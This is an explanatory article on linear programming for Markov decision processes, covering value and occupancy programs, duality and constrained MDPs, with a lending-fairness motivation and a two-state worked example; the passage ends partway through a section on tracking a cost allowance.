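# Linear programs for Markov decision processes, and when constraints between two groups' policies can be met

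## What are a Markov decision process and a linear program?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose consequences are partly random. At each step, a decision maker observes a system's state, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) gives the example of a retailer who checks the stock every midnight and decides how much to reorder. A bank that decides whether to lend to the same person each time they apply faces the same kind of problem.

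A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solving a certain linear program gives the best way to act in an MDP. Limits on how the decision maker may act, such as a budget or a rule that two groups of applicants receive loans equally often, can often be added to that program as extra constraints.

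### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the decision maker takes action a in state s. The reward r(s,a) is the average gain from taking a in s, and a cost is a negative reward. The start distribution μ gives the probability μ(s) of beginning in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

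"Markov" means that the past affects rewards and transitions only through the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller chooses what the state includes. If a default two years ago changes an applicant's chance of repaying today, the state should include a record of that default.

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, build a lending model of this kind. Each applicant has a true repayment probability that the bank cannot see. The state is the two numbers the bank uses to estimate it, which work like running counts of repayments and defaults. If the bank approves a loan, the matching count rises by one when the applicant repays or defaults. A denial could leave both counts unchanged, since the bank learns nothing from it, but the model also allows a denial to add a fixed amount to the count of defaults, because a rejected applicant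 may borrow elsewhere at a higher price and become less able to repay. The bank's decision therefore affects the applicant's next state. The bank's reward is expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The model treats what the applicant gets, a loan or no loan, as a separate quantity, which is important for fairness.

A cruder model with only two states, good standing and poor standing, keeps the essential feature that approval and denial lead to different futures.

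A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, for instance "approve in good standing, deny in poor standing". A randomised policy might approve an applicant in poor standing three times in ten. Both are stationary, meaning that the rule depends only on the current state and stays the same at every step. A bank could also base its decisions on the whole history of past applications, but when the only aim is to maximise discounted reward, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent and randomised ones, as Puterman and Chan point out. The linear programming approach still uses randomised policies because it relies on probabilities that vary continuously, whereas two actions in each of two states allow only four deterministic policies.

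Discounting makes an endless stream of rewards add up to a finite number. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value, so the total is

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The discount factor γ can be read as the chance that the bank's relationship with the applicant continues for another step, so at 0.9 the bank expects ten dealings with the applicant. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ gives a weighted average reward per step, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ sum to 1.

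The value function of a policy, V(s; π), is the expected discounted reward from state s onward when the decision maker follows π. It satisfies one equation per state: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next,

V(s; π) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′; π) ].

For a fixed policy these are ordinary linear equations. For the best achievable value V(s), the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

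V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation, which has exactly one solution. The decision maker gets an optimal policy from that solution by taking, in each state, any action that attains the maximum. Such a policy is called "greedy" (Guo and Laurière, 2026, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contains a proof that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal if and only if its value function solves the equation.

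Suppose that a loan to an applicant in good standing earns the bank 1 and leaves the applicant in good standing. A loan to an applicant in poor standing loses the bank an amount ℓ on average, but lifts the applicant into good standing half the time. A denial earns nothing and leads to poor standing. With γ = 0.9, good standing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the bank. In poor standing, denying forever is worth 0, so approval is better exactly when ℓ is less than the expected gain from a recovery, 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5, which is four and a half times what a good loan earns. If ℓ = 1, approval makes poor standing worth 3.5/0.55, or about 6.4. A bank that considers only the current step (γ = 0) would deny every applicant in poor standing, so they would stay there.

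"Optimal" here means optimal from every state. If only the start distribution μ counts, an optimal policy can choose a bad action in a state that the system never reaches, because that action has no effect on the total. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the value function of such a policy need not solve the Bellman equation. Linear programs for MDPs can also produce such policies, since they use μ as the start distribution.

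The Bellman equation would be a linear system if it didn't contain a maximum. Linear inequalities can handle the maximum, because the maximum of several numbers is the smallest number that is at least as large as each of them.

### Linear programs

A linear program in standard form reads

maximise cᵀx subject to Ax = b, x ≥ 0.

Here x is a list of n variables, c holds their coefficients in the objective, and each of the m rows of the matrix A, with its entry in b, gives one equation. Every variable must be zero or positive. *Lecture Notes for Linear Programming* (Goemans, 2010) lists the steps that convert any linear program into this form. Minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative. A variable that may take either sign is replaced by the difference of two non-negative ones. An inequality becomes an equation by introducing a non-negative slack variable equal to the difference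 between its two sides.

One of his examples serves for everything below: maximise 5x₁ + 4x₂ subject to

x₁ ≤ 4
x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 10
3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 16

with x₁ and x₂ non-negative. Adding slack variables x₃, x₄ and x₅ gives the standard form, three equations in five variables: x₁ + x₃ = 4, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₄ = 10 and 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₅ = 16.

A point is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and a program is feasible if at least one such point exists. One extra constraint can make a program infeasible. Here, adding x₁ ≥ 5 would do so because it contradicts the first row.

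Each linear inequality restricts the feasible points to one side of a line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane). The points that satisfy every inequality form the feasible set, which is a convex polyhedron. "Convex" means that the straight segment between any two feasible points is also feasible. A polyhedron that fits inside a ball is called a polytope. The feasible set in the example is a polytope, a five-sided region of the plane.

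A vertex is a corner of this set: a feasible point that does not lie on the segment between two other feasible points. There is an equivalent description that a computer can work with. At a vertex, enough constraints hold with equality to leave only one possible point. In standard form with m independent rows, this means that at most m of the n variables are non-zero. The five vertices of the example, each with exactly three non-zero variables out of five, are:

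| Vertex (x₁, x₂) | Slacks (x₃, x₄, x₅) | Objective 5x₁ + 4x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 10, 16) | 0 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 6, 4) | 20 |
| (4, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 28 |
| (3, 3.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 29 |
| (0, 5) | (4, 0, 6) | 20 |

The best vertex has value 29, and no other feasible point does better. The lecture notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* explain this geometrically. All points with objective value t lie on the line 5x₁ + 4x₂ = t, which slides across the region as t grows. The line last touches the region at a vertex or along a whole edge, whose ends are vertices.

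The textbook chapter *Theory of Linear Programming* proves algebraically, in any dimension, that some optimum is a vertex whenever the feasible set is a non-empty polytope. The proof starts from a feasible point that is not a vertex. Such a point lies between two other feasible points, so the equations hold all along the line through them, and the objective does not fall in at least one direction along that line. Moving in that direction eventually brings some positive variable to zero, because the set is bounded. The new point is at least as good as the old one and has at least one more zero. The number of zeros cannot grow forever, so repeating this step eventually reaches a vertex. There may be other optima too, for example along a whole edge.

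There are finitely many vertices, but in practice far too many to check one by one. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, instead moves from vertex to vertex without ever making the objective worse.

### Duality

We can use the constraints to prove that 29 is the maximum without checking every corner. Doubling the third row gives 6x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 32, and since x₁ is not negative, 5x₁ + 4x₂ can't exceed 32 either. Adding all three rows gives the tighter bound 5x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 30. Adding half of the second row to one and a half times the third gives 5x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5 + 24 = 29.

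The search for the best such combination is itself a linear program, the dual of the original (the primal). For a primal in standard form it reads

minimise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≥ c.

The dual has one multiplier in y for each row of the primal and one constraint for each primal variable. The multiplier of an equation can have either sign, unless the equation includes a slack variable, whose column forces the multiplier to be non-negative. In the example, the dual is to minimise 4y₁ + 10y₂ + 16y₃ subject to y₁ + y₂ + 3y₃ ≥ 5 and 2y₂ + 2y₃ ≥ 4, with all three multipliers non-negative. The solution is y = (0, 0.5, 1.5), the combination just used, with value 29.

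Three theorems connect the two programs. Weak duality is the inequality cᵀx ≤ bᵀy for every feasible x and every feasible y, so any feasible y puts a ceiling on the primal. By strong duality, if either program has a finite optimum then so does the other, and the two optimal values are equal. Complementary slackness is a test for optimality: a feasible x and a feasible y are both optimal if and only if

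xⱼ · (Aᵀy − c)ⱼ = 0 for every variable j.

Each primal variable is zero or its dual constraint holds with equality (or both). At the optimum of the example, x₁ and x₂ are positive, and both dual constraints hold with equality (0.5 + 4.5 = 5 and 1 + 3 = 4). The slack x₃ is 1, so the multiplier y₁ of the first row must be 0. The other two multipliers are positive, so the slacks x₄ and x₅ are zero.

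A multiplier is the rate at which the optimum changes as its constraint's limit changes. If the limit in the second row goes from 10 to 11, the best vertex moves to (2.5, 4.25) and the optimum rises from 29 to 29.5, an increase of y₂ = 0.5. The multiplier for x₁ ≤ 4 is zero because the best plan has x₁ below 4. For a lender, a multiplier would be the profit it gives up for each unit by which some limit on its lending tightens.

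Duality can also show that a linear program has no feasible point. If the dual objective can decrease without limit, the primal has none, because by weak duality the objective value of any feasible primal point would be a lower bound on the dual objective. Goemans uses this to derive a form of Farkas' lemma, which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for Ax = b to have a non-negative solution.

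A bank that wants only profit can use any policy, so a feasible policy always exists. If the policy has to meet requirements, there may be no feasible one. Wen and colleagues proved that in some MDPs no policy gives two groups equal average outcomes, and that in others the best policy that does so has to randomise. The first question is therefore how to turn a problem about policies into a linear program, whose variables are occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that a policy spends on each state and action. The second is how to tell whether any policy meets a given list of requirements.

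## How does finding the best policy become a linear program?

The maximum in the Bellman optimality equation disappears if one inequality per action takes the place of the single equation for each state:

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and every action a.

Here v is any list of numbers, one per state, and V is still the optimal value function. Each inequality is linear in v. V satisfies all of them, but so do many other lists, and the linear program must single out V. For example, adding 100 to every entry of V raises the left side of each inequality by 100 and the right side by only 100γ, so the inequalities still hold.

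We can check every step numerically on a system with two states and two actions. The system starts in state 1, and γ = ½. The action "stay" keeps it in its current state and gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. The action "switch" moves it to the other state and gives no reward. Staying in state 1 forever gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − ½) = 2. Staying in state 2 forever gives 3/(1 − ½) = 6, so switching from state 1 at once and then staying gives 0 + ½ × 6 = 3. The best policy is to switch in state 1 and stay in state 2, and V = (3, 6).

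### The value program

Any v that satisfies the inequalities is at least as large as V in every state. To see why, let m be the smallest of the differences v(s) − V(s), let s be the state where it occurs, and let a be a best action in s. Then

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) (V(s′) + m) = V(s) + γm.

So m ≥ γm, and because γ is less than 1, m cannot be negative.

V is therefore the smallest feasible list in all states at once, and minimising any weighted sum of the entries of v, with weights that are not negative, will reach it. The start distribution supplies natural weights:

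minimise (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s) v(s)
subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

This is the value program. The factor 1 − γ puts the objective on a per-step scale and does not change which v is best.

In the example, the four inequalities are v(1) ≥ 1 + ½v(1), v(1) ≥ ½v(2), v(2) ≥ 3 + ½v(2) and v(2) ≥ ½v(1). The third gives v(2) ≥ 6, so the second gives v(1) ≥ 3. The point (3, 6) satisfies all four, so it is the solution, and its objective value is ½ × 3 = 1.5.

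Giving a state zero weight can leave its value undetermined. If the system started in state 2, the objective would be ½v(2), and the program would still give v(2) = 6, but v(1) could be anything from 3 to 12. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013), a survey of linear programming for MDPs, avoids this by giving every state a positive weight when the decision maker faces no further constraints.

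The value program finds V, and a greedy policy follows from V. But a budget or a rule about how often the bank approves loans concerns the decision maker's actions, so it can't be written as a constraint on the program's variables, which are values.

Using the action probabilities π(a|s) as variables doesn't give a linear program. Suppose the decision maker in the example switches with probability p in state 1 and always stays in state 2. The average discounted reward is then (1 + 2p)/(1 + p), which isn't linear in p because p affects both what the decision maker does in state 1 and how much time the system spends there. The dual of the value program has variables in which the average discounted reward is linear.

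### The dual of the value program

Take one multiplier x(s,a) ≥ 0 for each inequality, multiply, and add up all the results. Non-negative multipliers preserve the direction of the inequalities, so every feasible v satisfies

Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) [ v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] ≥ Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a).

Now collect the terms on the left that contain the same entry of v. The coefficient of v(s′) is

Σₐ x(s′,a) − γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

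If this coefficient equals (1 − γ)μ(s′) for every state s′, the left side is the objective of the value program, and the right side is a lower bound on it. Equality is needed because entries of v can be positive or negative.

The dual is the search for the best such bound:

maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a)
subject to Σₐ x(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every s′,
x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

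This is the occupancy program, and its equations are the flow equations. The left side of each is the time spent in state s′. The right side is the time that starts in s′ plus the time that arrives there from any state, including s′. Adding the flow equations over all states gives Σx = (1 − γ) + γΣx, so the variables sum to 1 without a separate constraint.

The occupancy program is in the standard form Ax = b, x ≥ 0. Its dual is the value program, with v(s′) as the multiplier on the flow row of state s′. Cevher (2025), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, counts |S||A| variables and |S| + |S||A| constraints for |S| states and |A| actions, where the second term counts the sign constraints. Cevher and Kallenberg call the value program the primal, whereas Guo and Laurière use that name for the occupancy program.

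For the example the flow equations are

x(1,stay) + x(1,switch) = ½ + ½ [ x(1,stay) + x(2,switch) ]
x(2,stay) + x(2,switch) = ½ [ x(1,switch) + x(2,stay) ].

Setting x(1,switch) = x(2,stay) = ½ and the other two variables to 0 satisfies both constraints and gives an objective of 3 × ½ = 1.5. Since v = (3, 6) also gives 1.5, both solutions are optimal by weak duality.

### Every policy is a point, and every point is a policy

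So far x is just a list of multipliers. It deserves the name occupancy measure because the feasible lists are exactly the discounted shares of time that policies produce. For a policy π, the definition is

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the probability is the chance that the system is in s at step t and the decision maker takes a.

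The discount factor γ can be read as a chance of continuing. If a bank's customer leaves with probability 1 − γ after each dealing, and a new one, whose state has distribution μ, replaces them, then over the long run x(s,a) is the share of dealings in which the customer is in state s and the action is a. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) interprets x(s,a) equivalently as the probability that the system is in state s with action a at a random time t, chosen with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ.

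They also prove that for any bounded function f of state and action, (1 − γ) times the expected discounted total of f equals Σ f(s,a)x(s,a), which is linear in x. If f = r, this sum is the objective of the occupancy program. If f is 1 for a loan and 0 for a denial, it is the discounted share of steps on which the bank lends.

**From policy to point.** Every policy's occupancy satisfies the flow equations. Add the definition over actions, which gives (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′), and separate the first step from the rest. The first step contributes (1 − γ)μ(s′). At any later step t, the system reaches s′ from some state and action at step t − 1, so

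Pr(sₜ = s′) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s, aₜ₋₁ = a).

Multiplying the probability of being in s′ at step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ and summing over t ≥ 1 gives γ Σ P(s′|s,a)x(s,a), the second term of the flow equation. This holds for every policy, including one whose choices depend on the past, because only the transitions have to be Markov.

**From point to policy.** Every x that satisfies the flow equations and has no negative entries is the occupancy of the stationary policy

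π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

Write x(s) for the denominator, so that x(s,a) = x(s)π(a|s). Substituting this into the flow equations leaves one unknown per state:

x(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ [ Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) ] x(s).

For a fixed π, this system has only one solution. If two solutions differed by d, then d(s′) would equal γ times a sum of the d(s) weighted by transition probabilities. The transition probabilities out of each state sum to 1, so Σ|d(s)| would be at most γ times itself, and it must be zero because γ < 1. By the first half of the argument, the time that π spends in each state also solves the system, so it must equal x(s). Multiplying both by π(a|s) shows that the occupancy of π equals the original x(s,a).

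Maximising over policies is therefore the same as maximising over x. In the example with switching probability p, the occupancies are x(1,stay) = (1 − p)/(1 + p) and x(1,switch) = x(2,stay) = p/(1 + p). These are still ratios in p, but the reward, x(1,stay) + 3x(2,stay), is linear in x.

### States that the policy never visits

If x(s) = 0, the formula for π(a|s) is 0/0, and we can choose any action probabilities in that state. The proof above still holds, because both sides of x(s,a) = x(s)π(a|s) are zero for any π. Several policies can therefore have the same occupancy, so Guo and Laurière define the map from occupancies to policies to return a set of policies.

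This freedom is why the program can return a policy that is optimal from μ and bad from other states. Suppose the example starts in state 2. The optimal occupancy is x(2,stay) = 1 and state 1 has zero occupancy, so the decision maker can choose "stay" there. If the system began in state 1, that choice would earn 2 instead of 3. Giving every state a positive start probability removes the problem, because the flow equation then forces x(s) to be at least (1 − γ)μ(s), which is positive. Without further constraints, a policy that is optimal for such a μ is optimal from every state. With limits on cost, however, the best policy generally depends on where the system starts, as Kallenberg points out.

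### Why remembering the past adds nothing

Suppose the decision maker in the example stays on the first step, switches on the second and then stays forever. This policy is not stationary, because it takes different actions in state 1 at different times. The discount weights of the steps, multiplied by 1 − γ, are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The first step puts ½ on (1,stay), the second puts ¼ on (1,switch), and the rest put ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ¼ on (2,stay). The average reward is ½ + 3 × ¼ = 1.25.

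Dividing each action's occupancy in state 1 by the state's total mass, ¾, gives a stationary policy that stays with probability ⅔ and switches with probability p = ⅓. This policy has the same occupancy and the same average reward, (1 + 2p)/(1 + p) = 1.25.

Any policy's occupancy satisfies the flow equations, even if its choices depend on the full history, and some stationary policy has the same occupancy. This stronger theorem is an exercise in *Homework 3* for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning.

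The two policies have the same expected discounted totals, but their individual runs can differ. The policy with a memory always earns exactly 2.5. The stationary policy earns 3 if it switches at once, 2.5 if it switches on the second step, 2.25 on the third, and so on towards 2, with an average of 2.5. The difference would matter to a decision maker who dislikes risk and to an applicant who wants to know when a loan will come, but occupancies contain no information about how much the total varies or when the loan arrives.

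### Vertices are deterministic policies

In the example the feasible set is a triangle, because only three of the points that satisfy the flow equations are vertices:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | x(1,stay) | x(1,switch) | x(2,stay) | x(2,switch) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| switch | stay | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1.5 |
| switch | switch | 0 | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |

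Of the four deterministic policies, the two that stay in state 1 never reach state 2 and share a vertex.

A point is a vertex of the occupancy program if and only if it is the occupancy of a deterministic policy. Suppose a vertex has positive mass at k states. The columns of its positive variables are linearly independent, because otherwise one could move a little way in two opposite directions without leaving the feasible set. If a state has no mass, the terms on the right side of its flow row are non-negative and add up to zero, so no action with positive mass leads there, and the row has only zeros in the columns of the positive variables. Those columns therefore have non-zero entries in only k rows, so there are at most k of them. Each of the k visited states needs at least one positive variable, so each has exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there.

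For the converse, suppose the occupancy of a deterministic policy lay between two other feasible points. No entry can be negative, so both points would be zero wherever the occupancy is zero. They would then put all their mass on the policy's actions, so by the correspondence theorem both would equal the policy's occupancy, which contradicts the assumption that they are other points.

In *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, Wolfe and Dantzig (1959) used this kind of count to show that, for long-run average costs, some optimal solution has at most one positive variable per state.

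Since a linear program with a bounded, non-empty feasible set has an optimum at a vertex, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal among all policies. This result is usually proved from the Bellman equation instead. The linear program also avoids checking every deterministic policy. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are 1,048,576 such policies, while the occupancy program has 40 variables and 20 equations.

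Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that, for long-run averages, neighbouring vertices differ in the action of exactly one state, so a policy on the edge between them needs to randomise only in that state. The same holds for discounted occupancies, apart from unvisited states, where the choice of action is free. This is because discounted occupancies are long-run shares of time in a process that restarts from μ with probability 1 − γ after each step.

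Averaging two occupancies is not the same as averaging the two policies, however. The point halfway between the first two rows of the table is x(1,stay) = ½, x(1,switch) = x(2,stay) = ¼. It belongs to the policy that stays in state 1 with probability ⅔, not ½. Luo and Pappas give the general formula. If the occupancy has weight b on one vertex and 1 − b on the other, and the two policies spend shares n₁ and n₂ of their time in the state where they differ, the mixed policy follows the first with probability

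bn₁ / (bn₁ + (1 − b)n₂).

Here b = ½, n₁ = 1 and n₂ = ½, which gives ⅔. The policy that stays spends more time in state 1, so it accounts for more of the decisions there.

### Positive mass only on best actions

Define the slack of an action as the amount by which its inequality in the value program fails to be an equality:

z(s,a) = v(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Multiply each flow equation by v(s′), add them up, and subtract the total reward from both sides. For every x that satisfies the flow equations and every v, this gives

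(1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s)v(s) − Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a)x(s,a) = Σₛ,ₐ x(s,a) z(s,a).

The gap between the two objectives is the average slack of the actions the policy takes. Guo and Laurière prove the finite-horizon form of this identity and derive strong duality directly from it. V is feasible in the value program and a greedy policy takes only actions with zero slack, so the gap between the objectives for V and that policy is zero.

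When v = V, the slack z(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Complementary slackness, x(s,a)z(s,a) = 0 for every s and a, therefore means that an optimal policy puts positive mass only on best actions. If two actions tie for best, both have zero slack, and the policy can divide the mass between them in any proportion.

In the example, the slacks are 0.5 for staying in state 1, 4.5 for switching in state 2, and 0 for the two best actions. The identity gives any policy's loss without solving for its value function. The policy that stays in state 1 has x(1,stay) = 1, so it loses 0.5 and earns 1 instead of the optimal 1.5. The policy that always switches has x(2,switch) = ⅓, so it loses ⅓ × 4.5 = 1.5 and earns nothing.

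Each program's solution also shows how the optimum responds to changes in the other program's data. If the reward for staying in state 2 rises from 3 to 3.2, the optimum rises by x(2,stay) × 0.2 = 0.1, to 1.6. Because x(1,stay) = 0, raising the reward for staying in state 1 has no effect until the increase passes the slack of 0.5. Beyond that, staying forever earns more than 1.5 a step, which beats switching. Similarly, v(s) is the rate at which the optimum rises with start mass in state s. Moving a tenth of the start probability from state 1 to state 2 raises the optimum by ½ × 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.15.

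### A fixed number of steps, and long-run averages

If the process ends after a known step T, the best action can depend on how much time is left, so the program needs one occupancy per step. Guo and Laurière define it as the probability xₜ(s,a) that the system is in s and the decision maker takes a at step t. The constraints are

Σₐ x₀(s,a) = μ(s)
Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ Pₜ(s′|s,a) xₜ(s,a) for t = 0, …, T − 1,

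with all variables non-negative, and the objective is the sum of rₜ(s,a)xₜ(s,a) over steps, states and actions. No discounting is necessary, because the sum is finite. The policy is πₜ(a|s) = xₜ(s,a)/Σₐ′ xₜ(s,a′), with a free choice where the denominator is zero. The dual has a value vₜ(s) for each step and state, with vₜ(s) ≥ rₜ(s,a) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′|s,a)vₜ₊₁(s′) before the last step and v_T(s) ≥ r_T(s,a) at the end. They also show that a solution within ε of the optimum yields a policy within ε of the best, and conversely, so an approximate solution is still useful.

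If the two-state example runs for three steps without discounting, the best action and the optimal value in state 1 depend on how many steps are left. With one step left, staying is best because it gives a reward of 1 and switching gives 0. With two steps left, switching and then staying in state 2 gives a total of 3, while staying in state 1 for both steps gives 2. With three steps left, switching first is best and gives a total of 6. The program therefore needs a variable for each combination of state, action and step, which makes 12 variables instead of 4.

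For a process without an end and without discounting, the natural objective is the average reward per step in the long run. As γ approaches 1, the start term (1 − γ)μ(s′) vanishes from the flow equations and leaves

Σₐ x(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

The rate of entering each state must now equal the rate of leaving it. These equations no longer imply that the variables sum to 1 (x = 0 satisfies them), so the program needs that as an extra constraint. The dual is to minimise ρ subject to ρ + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)h(s′) for every state s and action a, where ρ represents the average reward and h(s) is the relative value of state s.

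This works well in a unichain MDP, where the system under any deterministic policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it begins. The two-state example is not unichain, because a policy that stays in both states never leaves the one where it starts. Its average-reward program has the optimum x(2,stay) = 1, with value 3, which doesn't determine an action for state 1. Choosing "stay" there would trap a system that starts in state 1, giving it an average reward of only 1.

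Kallenberg describes a remedy for MDPs in which some policy leads from any state to any other. It keeps the optimal actions in the states with positive mass. Then, one state at a time, it gives each remaining state an action that can lead to a state whose action is already chosen. In the example, this selects "switch".

When parts of the system can be permanently cut off from one another, the average-reward program needs a second family of variables, y(s,a), which Denardo and Fox introduced in 1968. Vertices of this larger program need not correspond to deterministic policies. In Kallenberg's three-state example, a vertex puts mass ¼ on each of two actions in the same state. The discounted program avoids both problems because each of its flow equations includes the start term, with weight 1 − γ.

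### The papers of around 1960

Economists and operations researchers arrived at these programs while working on inventories. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne (1959) introduced an unknown for each pair of state and decision, defined as their joint probability. These unknowns are the occupancies of the average-reward program. Manne offered the method as an efficient alternative to Bellman's functional equations. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrates the method with inventory control and describes the link between dynamic and linear programming as interesting whether or not it speeds up computation.

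Wolfe and Dantzig, both at the RAND Corporation, credited the formulation to Manne, François d'Epenoux and R. M. Oliver. They extended it by letting the decision maker choose transition probabilities from a set described by linear inequalities, instead of from a short list. This can make the number of variables enormous, so they used a decomposition method that generates a column only when the simplex method needs it.

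The discounted program comes from a 1960 paper in French by d'Epenoux on production and storage under uncertainty. An English paper, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963), combined dynamic and linear programming for problems with time discounting. Kallenberg credits Guy de Ghellinck and Manne with the average-reward program of 1960, which both formulated for MDPs in which every policy keeps visiting every state.

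*On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note printed directly after Manne's article, uses properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution makes only deterministic choices. Derman (1962) showed for several control problems that the optimal rules belong to a smaller class than the set of all possible rules, and that linear programs can find them.

The general average-reward case took longer. Derman complained in a 1970 textbook that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of its dual, and Kallenberg recalls that this remark prompted his doctoral work with Arie Hordijk. In 1979 they showed how to read an optimal deterministic policy from a vertex of the larger program. For the discounted case, Milosevic and Scherf cite the textbooks of Martin Puterman and Eitan Altman, and they cite an earlier survey by Kallenberg for the fact that the occupancies form a polytope.

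## What changes when total cost is limited?

In the two-state example, the best policy switches to state 2 at once and stays there, so it spends half of its discounted time in state 2. Suppose that the decision maker may spend at most a quarter of it there. In the occupancy program this limit is one more row:

x(2,stay) + x(2,switch) ≤ ¼.

The flow equation of state 2 gives x(1,switch) = x(2,stay) for every policy that always chooses to stay in state 2. If such a policy spends a share d of its time in state 2, it spends a share d switching from state 1 and 1 − 2d staying in state 1, so its average reward is (1 − 2d) + 3d = 1 + d. The reward rises with d, so the best policy uses the whole cost allowance. The solution is x(1,stay) = ½ and x(1,switch) = x(2,stay) = ¼, with an average reward of 1.25 instead of the 1.5 possible without the limit. The policy with this occupancy switches with probability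 ⅓ at each step in state 1.

### One row for each limit

The average of any function of state and action is linear in x, so the same step works for any cost. Let cₖ(s,a) be the amount of the k-th cost that action a incurs in state s, and let dₖ be the limit on its discounted average. (A limit on the discounted total becomes a limit on the average after multiplication by 1 − γ.) An MDP with limits of this kind is a constrained MDP, and Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook is the standard treatment. Its linear program is

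maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) x(s,a)
subject to the flow equations,
Σₛ,ₐ cₖ(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K,
x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The example has one cost, which is 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. A bank's cost might be the capital a loan ties up. A floor, such as a minimum share of approvals, can be written as a limit on a negative cost.

Policies with a memory still add nothing to the average reward, because the costs, like the reward, depend on the policy only through x.

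Some requirements on a whole distribution can also be written as limits on averages. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) constrains the distribution of a per-step reward z(s,a). For each level η in a range, the average shortfall of z below η must be no greater than that of a chosen benchmark. At a fixed η, the shortfall is a function of state and action, so each level adds one linear constraint to the program.

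All the costs must share the reward's discount factor, because x is defined with a single γ. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers problems with several discount factors. If at least one policy is feasible in such a problem, some optimal policy randomises only during an initial period and then follows a fixed deterministic rule, so the best policy may have to change over time. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* shows that finding the best stationary policy in such a problem is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

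### Why the limit doesn't fit the value program or the Bellman equation

Adding constraints on v to the value program cannot impose the cost limit. The program minimises, so an extra constraint can only raise its minimum or leave it unchanged. In the example, the minimum is 1.5, but the limit lowers the best reward to 1.25.

With the Bellman equation, the decision maker chooses the best action in each state separately, which assumes that the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the system got there. When total cost is limited, actions in different states draw on the same allowance, so the decision maker can't choose them independently. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) makes this point for limits on resources. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Moshe Haviv in which the policy that is optimal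 from the start is no longer optimal at a state the system reaches later.

In the two-state example, if the system started in state 2, the first step alone would put a weight of ½ on that state, so no policy could meet the limit of ¼. The constrained problem therefore has no value in state 2 to put into the Bellman equation, even though the optimal policy from state 1 goes there.

The remedy is to keep track of the allowance. If the average cost may be at most d and the current step costs c, the average over the remaining steps may be at most

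(d − (1 − γ)c) / γ.

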